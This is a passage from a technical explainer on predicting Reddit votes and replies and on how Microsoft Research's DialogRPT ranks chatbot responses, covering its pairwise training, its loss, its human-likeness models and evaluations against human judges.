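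The same overlap may explain why the gate gave the text about a quarter to a third less weight in situations typical of high karma than in those typical of low karma. Busy threads offer more replies, from which a model can infer a comment's appeal without using its text. Fang and colleagues suggest instead that people tend to endorse what others are endorsing, whatever the details of the comment, and herding of that kind does occur.

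Zayats and Ostendorf's examples show that the text of replies can help a model predict a comment's score. The comment "Republicans are fundamentally dishonest." set off a large discussion in Politics but ended at level 0. A version of the model that used no text predicted level 7, as did a version that used the text of the comment and the earlier discussion but not of the replies. Only the full model, which also used the text of the replies, predicted the level correctly. In another thread, a joke about the Titanic reached level 7 with few replies, and the full model predicted its success because the replies called it a "nice joke" and an "accurate analogy".

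When a chatbot chooses a response, nobody has replied to that response yet. Zayats and Ostendorf acknowledge that the full discussion is useful only for analyzing past conversations, but they note that many replies arrive within minutes and could help with early predictions on a website. Without the text of the replies, their model scored 53.3 in AskMen, 55.0 in AskWomen and 49.9 in Politics. Even that version used the number of replies each comment had received, so these scores don't show how well the model would rank unsent messages.

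Zayats and Ostendorf's results suggest that a comment's text is more useful for predicting reactions when the model also uses the surrounding comments. When their simpler network treated each comment in isolation, adding its text improved predictions in AskMen and Politics but made them slightly worse in AskWomen. In the network that connected each comment to those around it, text helped in all three.

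### Karma as a reward

A comment with little karma can still lead to a popular exchange. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Combinatorial Action Space* (He, Ostendorf and colleagues, 2016) therefore used reinforcement learning to maximize karma over the whole discussion, not just at the next step.

Their agent followed a discussion as it unfolded. Whenever ten new comments had appeared under those it was following, it picked a fixed number of them, usually three, to follow next. Its reward was the final karma of the comments it picked. It learned to estimate the value of a choice $a$ in a situation $s$ as

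$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_1$ is the karma from the current choice, $r_2$, $r_3$ and so on are the karma from later choices, and $\gamma = 0.9$ makes each further step count 10% less than the one before. Agents that considered only the immediate karma did significantly worse.

In AskScience, choosing comments at random earned an average of 321 karma per discussion, compared with 656 for a simple linear model and 711 for the best neural network. Ji He and colleagues estimated that an agent with complete hindsight could earn about 2,109, so the best network's gain over random choice was roughly a fifth of the maximum possible gain.

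This agent received only text and no timing information, so its lead over random choice comes from the words. That makes the result more encouraging than the small gains in the other studies. But it does not measure how much words add to a prediction based on timing, because some of the useful words may only indicate that a comment appears in a favorable position.

The first version of the agent considered only a random sample of the possible sets of three comments. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge and Two-Stage Q-functions* (He, Ostendorf and He, 2017), used a quick model to score all 120 sets and a more elaborate one to choose among the best of them. This raised the average in AskScience to 834. The procedure resembles a chatbot's reranking, but the agent only chose which human comments to follow, and its choices had no effect on the discussion.

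### What DialogRPT shared with this work, and what was new

Several of these ideas reappear in DialogRPT, though its developers may not have taken them directly from the earlier studies. Gao and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and colleagues, but none of the five studies above that Mari Ostendorf of the University of Washington co-wrote with Jaech, Fang, Zayats and He between 2015 and 2017. The omission is a little surprising, since five of He's co-authors in 2016 worked at Microsoft Research, where DialogRPT was later developed.

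Jaech and colleagues compared comments from the same thread that appeared close together. Gao and colleagues did the same, but used only replies to the same message that were posted within an hour of each other. This removes most of the differences in thread position that had given the earlier model based on timing and structure its advantage.

Differences between communities are harder to account for in a chatbot. The earlier researchers generally trained a separate model for each subreddit, so a model for AskScience could learn to score expertise highly and one for AskMen could learn other preferences. A chatbot conversation does not take place in a subreddit, so a ranker has to infer from the conversation which preferences apply.

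The earlier models also captured very little about language. The agent built by He et al. used a vocabulary of 5,000 words and ignored their order, and Zayats and Ostendorf averaged the representations of the words in each comment, so both models treated "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical. Zayats and Ostendorf's model predicted level 0 for a quotation comparing the misuse of statistics to a drunk's use of lampposts, although the comment had reached level 6. They note that many popular comments rely on witty analogies, which a model can't interpret without some knowledge of the world. Gao et al. could instead start from DialoGPT, which was already trained on Reddit.

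None of the earlier researchers applied their models to machine-written replies. They trained them on comments that people had chosen to post, so the models had little chance to learn that a reply is bad if it merely repeats the user's sentence or contradicts itself halfway through. Gao and colleagues describe their work as the first to predict such feedback for dialogue systems.

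## How DialogRPT was trained on pairs of Reddit replies

Gao and colleagues trained their models on comparisons instead of raw counts. Each training example consisted of two human replies, and the model had to predict which one drew more feedback.

### Which replies make a pair

DialogRPT was trained on pairs of Reddit replies to the same parent message, posted within an hour of each other to limit the head start either could have.

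The winning reply in each pair must lead by a minimum margin, because a single voter can create a one-vote lead. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* code page sets the margin at 20 net votes for Updown and at 4 for Width and Depth. It also sets a minimum "rank gap" of 0.5, which presumably means that the two replies must be at least half the ranked list apart.

Finally, the winning reply must have more upvotes than downvotes. Without this rule, a reply at −2 would count as a good example when paired with one at −30, and a reply that drew many angry responses could win on Width.

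An invented thread shows the rules at work. Four people reply to the same message:

| Reply | Minutes after the message | Updown | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 64 | 2 |
| Q | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| R | 50 | 35 | 1 |
| S | 95 | −8 | 9 |

The hour limit rules out pairing S with P or Q. Leaving the rank gap aside, the other four pairs all qualify for Updown, with P beating Q and R, and R beating Q and S. For Width, Q beats P and R. P and R are too close to compare, and S can't beat R because it has more downvotes than upvotes.

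P and Q form a pair for both measures, but with opposite winners. The Updown model has to learn to prefer P and the Width model to prefer Q, which is one reason to train a separate model for each measure. The rule drops the pair containing S instead of reversing it, so the Width model isn't trained to treat S as either a good reply or a bad one. A reply that splits its voters almost evenly can still win, even if the answers to it are angry.

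Microsoft gives two conflicting accounts of the minimum margin. The paper presents it as a rule for building the training pairs. According to the code page, the thresholds were "not applied to training" and only select less noisy pairs for validation and testing. If the code page is right, the training data include many pairs such as 3 votes against 2, where the winner is close to random. That would weaken the signal but not necessarily reverse it. This is hard to check because the program that built the pairs relied on a copy of the Pushshift archive that is no longer on its server.

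Later work suggests that a margin also helps in training. Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a similar collection of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. On pairs from a cooking subreddit, they compared ordinary training with training only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. Training on this smaller, cleaner set improved predictions on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and did no real harm on the others.

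DialogRPT sets its margin as a difference in votes, whereas SHP uses a ratio. A minimum difference of 20 admits a pair with 1,020 and 1,000 votes but excludes one with 15 and 1, although the second pair is probably better evidence of what readers preferred. The rank gap would remove some of the pairs with two very popular replies, but it can't restore the pairs with modest scores that the margin excluded.

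### Two years of replies

The training replies, from 2011 and 2012, gave 40.7 million pairs for Updown, 25.1 million for Depth and 22.3 million for Width, or 88.1 million in total. The headline figure of 133 million also counts pairs of a human reply and a random or machine-written one, which Gao and colleagues used for their human-likeness models. Updown probably has the most pairs because many replies get votes but no answers.

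These totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. Ten replies to one message can form up to 45 pairs, and the most popular reply may be the preferred one in nine of them. The Stanford researchers warn that this repetition makes it easy to *overfit*, meaning a model memorizes particular comments instead of learning what good ones have in common. They advise training for fewer passes through the data.

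Gao and colleagues tested DialogRPT on replies from 2013. Testing on a later year is stricter than testing on a random sample of the same threads, because the model can't score well by memorizing discussions from its training data.

However, the network had probably already seen many of the 2013 test replies. Its training started from DialoGPT, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on data extending through 2017. Those data contained no votes, but they could still have given the network some information about how many answers a reply received. They included every path through a comment tree, so a reply with many answers appeared many times. In the small tree described earlier, A is on three of the four paths and B is on one.

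Repetition makes a text more predictable to a model, so a strong leak should have given the winners on Width a lower forward perplexity. But choosing the reply with the lower forward perplexity picks the winner on Width only 51.3% of the time. The leak was therefore small if this baseline also came from DialoGPT, which seems likely.

### From two replies to one number

Gao and colleagues started from the medium-sized DialoGPT, which has 345 million parameters. The ranking version reads the context $c$ followed by the response $r$ and outputs a single score, $h(c, r)$, instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts the network so that the winning reply in each pair scores higher than the losing one.

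The context and response together can be at most 50 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). If they are longer, the program cuts tokens from the front, so the oldest messages go first and the response usually stays whole. This limit suits Reddit's short exchanges but works poorly for long answers. An 80-token response would lose its first 30 tokens and the entire context, so the model would have to score the rest of the answer without the question.

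Suppose the winner of a pair gets the number $h^+$ and the loser gets $h^-$. The model turns them into a predicted probability that the winner wins:

$$P = \frac{e^{h^+}}{e^{h^+} + e^{h^-}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{h^+}$ gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h^+ - h^-)}} = \sigma(h^+ - h^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the *sigmoid* function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Training should make the observed results as probable as possible, and this is the same as minimizing the loss

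$$L = -\log P = -\log \sigma(h^+ - h^-).$$

Developers of AI assistants later trained their preference models with the same loss.

When the two numbers are equal, $P$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the winner pulls ahead and grows roughly in proportion to the model's error when the loser is far ahead. The derivative shows how hard each pair pushes on the model:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^+} = -(1 - P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h^-} = 1 - P.$$

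A pair that the model already ranks correctly with 99% confidence barely changes the model, while a pair it confidently gets wrong changes it almost as much as any pair can. This makes training efficient when the labels are right, but when luck decided which reply did better, the large update teaches the model something false, and only the many other pairs can undo it.

With the published settings, each update uses 256 pairs, so one pass through the Updown data takes about 159,000 updates. Microsoft Research kept the version of each model that was most accurate on a validation set of 1,024 pairs.

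### The "I love NLP!" example

For readers, Gao and colleagues convert $h$ into a score between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid to it alone: $s = \sigma(h)$. One can recover $h$ from a printed score as $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. In the paper's example, the context is "I love NLP!", and the Updown model scores two responses:

| Response | Printed score $s$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it." | 0.612 | 0.456 |
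| "Me too!" | 0.171 | −1.579 |

The difference in $h$ is about 2.03, so the predicted probability that the textbook reply wins is $\sigma(2.03) = 0.88$. If this were a training pair, the loss would be $-\log 0.88$, or about 0.12, if the textbook reply had won, and about 2.16 if "Me too!" had won.

The downloadable model gives slightly different results. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-updown* lists scores of 0.613 for the textbook reply and 0.111 for "Me too!". The textbook reply's score has hardly changed, but its predicted chance of beating "Me too!" has risen to 0.93 because the other score fell.

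For Width, the example compares "Me too!" with "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" The paper gives scores of 0.033 and 0.687, and Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-width* lists 0.029 and 0.701. Both pairs of scores imply at least a 98% chance that the question draws more replies. This probability is higher than the one in the textbook example, which makes sense because the person asking the question wants replies, while the person giving away the textbook did not ask for upvotes.

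### Why a score of 0.612 is not a 61% chance

The printed scores look like probabilities, and the page for the Updown model describes its score as predicting how likely the response is to get upvoted. The training gives no support for reading them that way. Suppose one adds some number $k(c)$ to the score $h$ of every response to context $c$. The loss for any pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big((h^+ + k(c)) - (h^- + k(c))\big) = -\log \sigma(h^+ - h^-),$$

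which is what it was before. The number can be different for every context, and the loss still won't change. In the "I love NLP!" example, all of these versions fit the training data equally well:

| Added to both values of $h$ | Score of the textbook | Score of "Me too!" | Predicted chance that the textbook wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.612 | 0.171 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 0.921 | 0.604 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.176 | 0.027 | 0.88 |

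DialogRPT's training makes its scores meaningful only for comparing responses to the same message. The 0.612 for the reply about the textbook therefore doesn't mean that 61% of readers would upvote it, or that it has a 61% chance of a positive score on Reddit.

This does no harm in reranking, where all the candidates answer the same message. It matters when someone compares scores from different conversations, for example to decide which of two chatbots is better. The code page includes a suggestion to use DialogRPT as an evaluation metric, and its scoring program prints averages over several contexts. Such averages may still carry some information, because one network computes all the scores. There is no obvious reason it would add a large number to the scores in one conversation and subtract it in the next, though the training doesn't prevent this.

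An absolute score requires a different kind of label. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a model on single Reddit comments and counted a comment as a success if its score reached at least 40% of its parent's. The model's output therefore estimates the chance of passing that threshold. It was right for 70.8% of comments, though this figure is not comparable with DialogRPT's pairwise accuracy because the tasks differ. However, a late reply under a very popular comment will usually count as a failure, even if the few people who read it loved it. DialogRPT's hour limit is meant to prevent much of this kind of error.

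### How often the models picked the winner

On 5,000 test pairs for each measure, the models clearly beat the perplexity scores that chatbots had relied on until then:

| Method | Updown | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.488 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| DialogRPT | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.752 |

With 5,000 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 0.486 and 0.514, so forward perplexity does no better than chance. How predictable a reply is seems to have almost nothing to do with whether Reddit users like it or answer it. This is a problem for a chatbot trained only to imitate, because the quantity it learned to maximize can't separate the replies people enjoyed from the ones they ignored.

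Reverse perplexity did somewhat better, probably because it favors replies that are specific to their context. Baselines that used only a reply's length or simple word counts reached 0.53 to 0.60. DialogRPT scored higher, so it learned more than a preference for long replies or popular words, though word counts alone have some predictive value.

The test pairs were fairly easy, however. Both accounts agree that the margin applied to them, so the winner led by at least 20 net votes, 4 replies, or 4 levels of discussion. Such pairs come from the busy minority of threads and have unusually clear results. Jaech and colleagues reported lower accuracy, but on pairs without any minimum gap, so the difference is weak evidence of how much better the newer model is.

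The Stanford researchers also found that preferences were easier to predict when the gap in scores was larger. Their larger model picked the preferred reply 72 to 73% of the time overall, and between 65% and 80% of the time in individual subreddits. Because accuracy varies with the gap, they recommend reporting a curve of accuracy at each score ratio instead of a single number. Gao and colleagues' 0.683 corresponds to the easier part of such a curve.

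A chatbot's candidate responses are likely to be among the harder cases to rank. In a demonstration on the code page, DialoGPT wrote ten responses to "Can we restart 2020?", and the Updown model scored the top two 0.431 and 0.429. The first proposed going back to the beginning and starting from there, and the second was "I think I'll just sit here and wait for 2020". By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first has a 50.2% chance of beating the second and a 79% chance of beating "I'm down", one of the weak candidates. A ranker like this may be more useful for discarding weak responses than for finding the best one. Jaech and colleagues' models had shown a similar pattern with karma.

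### Words that gain and lose

Gao and colleagues also looked at individual words. Questions tended to gain Depth, which makes sense because an answer to a question often gets a response. Replies with "lol" or "wow" tended to do poorly, since such words express a reaction and leave the next person nothing to add. In this respect, ranking replies by feedback counters the blandness of older chatbots.

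Questions seem to do less well with voters. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) analyzed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the community. Posts with many questions had about 30% lower odds of a high score. Posts that invited a broad discussion, rather than asking for help with a narrow problem, had about 43% higher odds.

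These posts started threads, and a question in the middle of a conversation may be received differently. Still, the contrast is consistent with the weak correlation between Updown and Depth. It also matters when choosing a ranker, because a chatbot that picks its replies by Depth will probably ask a lot of questions, and users may like that less than the reply counts suggest.

In the same analysis, clear, readable writing raised the odds of a high score, and tentative, hedged language lowered them. If replies follow the same pattern, a model trained on votes would learn to score "this might be caused by" below "this is caused by", whether or not the doubt was justified. Requiring a minimum vote margin can't correct this, because the margin would reflect a real preference among voters rather than chance differences in exposure.

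### What the pairing leaves uncontrolled

The one-hour limit is the same for every thread, so it controls for a reply's head start well in quiet threads but poorly in busy ones. In a busy thread, a reply posted in the first minute may be at the top with dozens of votes before its rival appears. Busy threads are also where replies are most likely to reach the minimum margin. Some of DialogRPT's winners must therefore have won because they were first, and a model can learn to treat features of quick replies, such as brevity or an obvious joke, as signs of quality.

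SHP handles order more strictly. It includes a pair only if the preferred comment was posted later and still ended with the higher score. An early comment might lead only because it was visible for longer, but that can't explain a later comment's lead. In the invented thread above, this rule would keep only the pair in which R beats Q. The rule discards a great deal of data, and it may also overcorrect, because when every winner is the later comment, anything that delays a comment becomes correlated with winning.

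Length could be a sign that a comment was posted late, since longer comments take longer to write. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that the relative length of the two comments provides some, but not all, of the usable information in SHP's pairs. It's unclear how much of this comes from readers who value detail and how much from the selection of late comments. DialogRPT's pairs do not match replies on length either.

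Herding also remains after pairing, but it is weaker. Differences between topics in how easily votes snowball mostly cancel out when both replies come from the same thread. Luck in the first few votes can still affect each reply's score, and requiring a minimum margin between the scores does not screen this out. It may even favor pairs in which a lucky vote set off a long run of others, because those runs produce large gaps. The Stanford researchers acknowledge the same weakness in SHP, whose labels may differ from the result of a vote with the current score hidden.

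The pairing also does not identify the community whose preferences the model is predicting. The input omits the subreddit name, so the only clue to the community is at most 50 tokens of text.

This turns out to cost less than one might expect. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, trained models with the same loss on pairs of Reddit comments, once with the subreddit's name in the input and once without it:

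| Group of subreddits | Accuracy without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The subreddit's name helped most where one would expect communities to disagree about values or, as with history, about what counts as a proper answer. Even there, the gain was about one percentage point. Readers can often tell the community from the question itself, and most of what wins votes in one subreddit presumably wins them in similar ones.

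DialogRPT looks worse in a newer test. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell comments in the top 5% of their subreddit from comments in the bottom 70%, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits written in 2016 and 2017. DialogRPT scored a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group 59% of the time. They conclude that patterns learned from Reddit as a whole do not capture what a particular community approves of.

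Their other results suggest that community taste is only a small part of the explanation. A newer language model that they trained on all 15 subreddits together reached 0.73, and separate copies for each subreddit averaged 0.74. The gap between 0.59 and 0.73 must have other causes. The newer model was trained on comments from the same subreddits and months, while DialogRPT's training replies were about five years older. The test also compares comments from different threads, and DialogRPT's loss doesn't put scores from different threads on a common scale. The 0.59 is therefore a good reason not to use DialogRPT to sort a whole subreddit, but it's weaker evidence about how well the model ranks replies to one message.

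Even the most careful pairs would still reflect some of what the votes reward. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open language models on SHP, which has the stricter rule on order, and tested how helpful their answers were. All three scored lower than before the training. The researchers suspect the votes, which reflect visibility, humor and community norms as well as helpfulness. They also point out that the models learned to write like forum commenters, while the AI judge compared their answers with an assistant's, so the votes may not be the only cause. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not close the gap with other sources of human preferences.

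## Ranking replies written by a machine

Like the earlier karma models, the feedback models learned only from replies that people had written. But a chatbot has to rank a language model's replies, which may not address the question or may become incoherent.

Gao and colleagues measured part of this problem by pairing a real reply to a message with a random reply from elsewhere on Reddit. Guessing would pick the real reply in 50% of pairs. The Updown model scored the real reply higher in 52.6% of pairs, the Width model in 51.7% and the Depth model in 51.2%.

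The training explains this result. Both replies in a training pair answered the same message, and most were presumably on topic, so relevance seldom determined which one got more upvotes or replies. A model could do well by learning that people reply to questions and upvote offers of free textbooks, without making much use of the context. Such a model may score the offer of a free textbook highly even when it is unrelated to the conversation.

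### The human-likeness model

Gao and colleagues therefore trained a *human-likeness model* to tell real replies from fakes. It has the same design and loss as the feedback models, but the losing reply in each pair is a fake. In 40.7 million pairs, the fake was a random human reply, so the model had to learn whether a reply fits its context. In another 5.3 million, DialoGPT wrote the fake, so the model could learn that generator's typical faults.

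For the pairs that matched a human reply with a machine-written one, Gao and colleagues used only highly rated human replies. DialoGPT's replies can pass for human, and a careless human reply is a poor example of what a chatbot should say.

The table shows how often each model picked the real reply, and how often it picked the more upvoted of two human replies.

| Model | Real vs. random | Real vs. machine-written | More upvoted of two human replies |
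|---|---|---|---|
| Updown model | 0.526 | 0.667 | 0.683 |
| Human-likeness model, random fakes only | 0.843 | 0.413 | 0.522 |
| Human-likeness model, both kinds of fakes | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.522 |

A model trained with only random replies as negative examples scored DialoGPT's reply above the human one in 59% of pairs. DialoGPT usually stays close to the topic, while people often wander off it, so a model that scores only relevance will tend to favor DialoGPT's replies. Adding machine-written replies as negative examples corrected this and also slightly improved the detection of random replies.

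The Updown model scored 0.667 on machine-written replies, which is surprisingly high because it had never trained on any. Gao and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT's replies may be less engaging than human ones. If the test pairs, like the training pairs, included only highly rated human replies, the model could also have picked many of them out by their popular style.

Microsoft Research released the human-likeness model as two models, one for each kind of fake reply. *DialogRPT-human-vs-rand* lists scores for three replies to "I love NLP!". "He is a great basketball player." gets 0.027, "Me too!" gets 0.631 and "Can you tell me how it works?" gets 0.754. The reply about basketball scores far below the other two, but "Me too!" scores nearly as high as the question because it fits the conversation and the model was not designed to penalize blandness.

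This model also works outside Reddit. Gao and colleagues mixed real replies with random ones and measured how many of the real ones the model ranked at the top. Half the candidates were real on Reddit, compared with one in twenty in the other three collections.

| Method | Reddit | DailyDialog (everyday conversations) | Twitter | PersonaChat (chats between people playing characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
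| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ConveRT | 0.760 | 0.380 | 0.439 | 0.197 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.775 | 0.457 | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| DialogRPT | 0.886 | 0.621 | 0.548 | 0.479 |

DialogRPT came first in all four, although on PersonaChat it barely beat reverse perplexity, which needs no fakes for its training.

The model for machine-written fakes is harder to interpret. Microsoft Research reports that it is about 98% accurate, compared with 88% for the single model in the paper, probably because it specializes in one kind of fake. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-human-vs-machine* lists a score of 0.605 for "Me too!" as a reply to "I love NLP!" and 0.000 for "I'm not sure if it's a good idea." The second reply is an odd response to enthusiasm, but good English. Perhaps DialoGPT writes such sentences much more often than popular Reddit users do, and the model has learned to recognize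 them.

An earlier experiment found that such classifiers can rely on superficial clues. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained a model to tell human email replies from those of Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short answers. The model was right 62.5% of the time, but it favored longer replies even when they were incoherent. It also gave low scores to common replies such as "Thank you!", which Smart Reply was known to overuse. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people prefer systems whose replies fool the classifier more often.

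A classifier can also become outdated when the generator changes. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) describes a chatbot whose training reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely its reply was to have come from a human. The classifier trained alongside the chatbot, so it could adapt as the chatbot's replies changed. DialogRPT's human-likeness model learned only from DialoGPT's output, so it may miss the faults of a different generator. Gao and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of fake replies, such as excessively repetitive ones.

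### Multiplying the scores

A chatbot's reply should be both human-like and well liked. Gao and colleagues combined the two requirements with a basic rule of probability:

$$P(\text{preferred and human-like} \mid c) = P(\text{preferred} \mid \text{human-like}, c) \times P(\text{human-like} \mid c).$$

The formula suits the models because the feedback models learned only from human replies. They can estimate how well people would like a reply *if* it is human-like, and the human-likeness model estimates how likely that is. The formula is exact, but using the models' scores as its two probabilities is an approximation.

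With $\pi_0$ for human-likeness and $s$ for the feedback scores, the combined score, or *ensemble*, is

$$s_{\text{total}} = \pi_0 \left( w_U\, s_{\text{Updown}} + w_D\, s_{\text{Depth}} + w_W\, s_{\text{Width}} \right),$$

where the weights $w$ determine how much each kind of feedback counts. Multiplication lets a very low human-likeness score veto a reply. If $\pi_0$ is 0.03, even a feedback score of 0.9 leaves a total of only 0.027.

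Addition is more forgiving. *LaMDA* (2022), on a chatbot model by Google, describes a ranker that first removes candidates with a low safety score and then ranks the rest by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

With these weights, a reply with a 0.3 chance of making sense scores 2.9 if it is certain to be specific and interesting. A reply with a 0.9 chance of making sense gets the same score with only a 0.1 chance of being specific and a 0.1 chance of being interesting. The triple weight on making sense penalizes nonsense but does not rule it out.

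The downloadable version of DialogRPT has two human-likeness scores, and it may penalize a low score on one of them less than the formula suggests. For five sample responses, Microsoft Research reports average scores of 0.861 from the model for random fakes and 0.525 from the model for machine-written ones. Combining the average feedback scores with the paper's weights gives 0.280. Multiplying this by the average of the two human-likeness scores gives 0.194, while multiplying it by both scores gives 0.127. The reported ensemble average is 0.206, closer to the first result, so the program probably averages the human-likeness scores. If so, an off-topic reply that sounds human loses only about half its score.

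On Reddit's test pairs, the ensemble picked the real reply over a random one 75.8% of the time and over a machine-written one 82.1% of the time, which is worse than the human-likeness model alone. It was also slightly less accurate than the feedback models at predicting Updown, Depth and Width, scoring 0.666, 0.675 and 0.746. But it did reasonably well on all five tests, while each of the separate models did little better than guessing on at least one.

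### The test with human judges

Gao and colleagues predicted Reddit's reactions as a step toward ranking machine-written replies, so they also asked people which of those replies they preferred. They collected 1,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same context, and showed each pair to five judges, who chose the response they would rather send or receive. The judges saw no votes, and a response's position on a page could not affect the result as it does on Reddit.

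Gao and colleagues used these judgments both to set the ensemble's weights and to test it. To keep the fitting and test data separate, they split the pairs into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward perplexity | 0.539 |
| Reverse perplexity | 0.548 |
| Updown, Depth and Width combined | 0.629 |
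| Human-likeness × Width | 0.749 |
| Human-likeness × Updown | 0.760 |
| Human-likeness × Depth | 0.762 |
| Human-likeness × all three combined | 0.792 |
| Human-likeness alone | not reported |

The full ensemble agreed with the judges in 79.2% of pairs. Both kinds of perplexity agreed with them at close to the chance rate, and given standard errors of about three percentage points, it is doubtful that either beat guessing.

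The feedback models alone reached 62.9%, so what they learned from Reddit votes and replies carries over, to some extent, to judges' opinions of machine-written text. Part of this result may come from detecting bad machine writing, since they could also distinguish DialoGPT's replies from human ones about two thirds of the time.

Human-likeness made a much larger difference. Multiplying it by a single feedback score gave at least 74.9%, 12 points more than all three feedback scores together. A language model's candidates often differ in whether they make sense, and judges presumably reject the ones that don't.

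### The missing comparison

Gao and colleagues did not report the accuracy of the human-likeness model on its own, so their results do not show how much the Reddit feedback added to it. The feedback models would have contributed nine points if that accuracy were 0.70, and nothing if it were 0.79.

The other rows don't show whether the feedback scores improve on human-likeness alone. Replacing a single feedback score with the fitted weighted combination raised accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.79, so the feedback scores do affect the ranking. But a single feedback score could have made the ranking less accurate than human-likeness alone, and the combination could merely have reversed that loss.

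Even the missing figure would not completely separate the two signals. The human-likeness model was trained partly on highly rated human replies, so its scores may partly reflect votes. This effect is probably small, because the model picked the more upvoted of two human replies only 52.2% of the time.

The figure would still matter to anyone building a chatbot. The released ensemble appears to run five networks on every candidate, and three of them predict feedback. Choosing one reply from 16 candidates therefore takes 80 scores. If human-likeness accounted for nearly all of the ensemble's benefit, a developer could drop the 48 feedback scores.

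At least one team left out DialogRPT's feedback models and used only its human-likeness scoring. *Proto* (2021) describes the team's chatbot, which competed in Amazon's Alexa Prize and chose among the outputs of several generators. The developers also used a second ranker, which they had trained to pick the right next sentence in a conversation. In one example, the user had just said they didn't know that ping pong came from Britain. Both rankers chose a response about a company called Ping Pong over one that credited the game's invention to a 19th-century man named Roger Federer.

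Proto's developers did not report a comparison with the feedback models either. They found that their rankers often failed to reject nonsensical, bland or self-contradictory responses, and added separate checks. For example, if the highest-scoring response contradicted something the chatbot had said in its last two turns, the program looked for another with a score within 0.02 of it. Users' average ratings rose slightly during the competition, but the developers changed too many things in that time for the ratings to show what the rankers contributed.

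### Which kind of feedback the judges favored

The fitted weights were 1.0 for Updown, 0.48 for Depth and −0.50 for Width. Gao and colleagues conclude that people prefer replies that are likely to be upvoted and to prolong the conversation but do not address too broad an audience.

The table shows the weighted scores for the paper's five replies to "I love NLP!". The reply about the textbook scores 0.612 + 0.48 × 0.409 − 0.50 × 0.319 = 0.65.

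| Reply | Updown | Depth | Width | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it." | 0.612 | 0.409 | 0.319 | 0.65 |
| "Can you tell me how it works?" | 0.348 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.36 |
| "It's super useful and more and more powerful!" | 0.296 | 0.164 | 0.054 | 0.35 |
| "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" | 0.332 | 0.562 | 0.687 | 0.26 |
| "Me too!" | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.18 |

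The request for a review paper has the highest Width score, meaning the model predicts it will get the most direct replies, yet it ranks fourth. This makes sense because "Can anyone recommend…" is a good question for a forum with thousands of readers, but a chatbot is talking to only one person. "Can you tell me how it works?" suits a single listener, and it has nearly as high a Width score and the highest Depth score.

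The weights for Depth and Width nearly cancel, so the formula is close to Updown plus half the difference between Depth and Width. A reply that scores equally on both gains almost nothing from the two combined. The judges' choices thus give little support to the idea that a reply is better simply because it draws more answers.

These weights are uncertain because Width and Depth are closely correlated, and when two inputs are so similar, a fit can often shift weight from one to the other with little effect on accuracy. Another 1,000 pairs might give noticeably different values. Gao and colleagues caution that the best weights may depend on the test set and on the judges' instructions. They also say that preference correlates best with Updown, but when human-likeness is included, the correlations are 0.470 for Updown, 0.467 for Depth and 0.465 for Width. These differences are much smaller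 than the standard errors of about 0.013.

The negative weight can also make the ranker favor less human-like replies when the weighted sum falls below zero. A reply that scores 0.1 on Updown, 0.2 on Depth and 0.6 on Width has a weighted sum of −0.10, and multiplying a negative sum by a higher human-likeness score lowers the total further. Negative sums should be rare because a high Width score usually comes with a high Depth score.

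### Scores without a common scale

Multiplying scores creates a more general problem. Training does not fix the overall level of the raw scores $h$ for a context, but adding the same constant to all of them can change which response has the highest product.

Suppose a chatbot has two candidates. Candidate A is human-like but dull, and candidate B is lively but probably broken:

| | Human-likeness | Feedback score | Product | Feedback score after lowering both $h$ by 2 | New product |
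|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.18** | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.240 | **0.048** |

The user gets reply A with the original scores and reply B after the change, even though both versions of the feedback model give B the same 90% chance of drawing more feedback than A.

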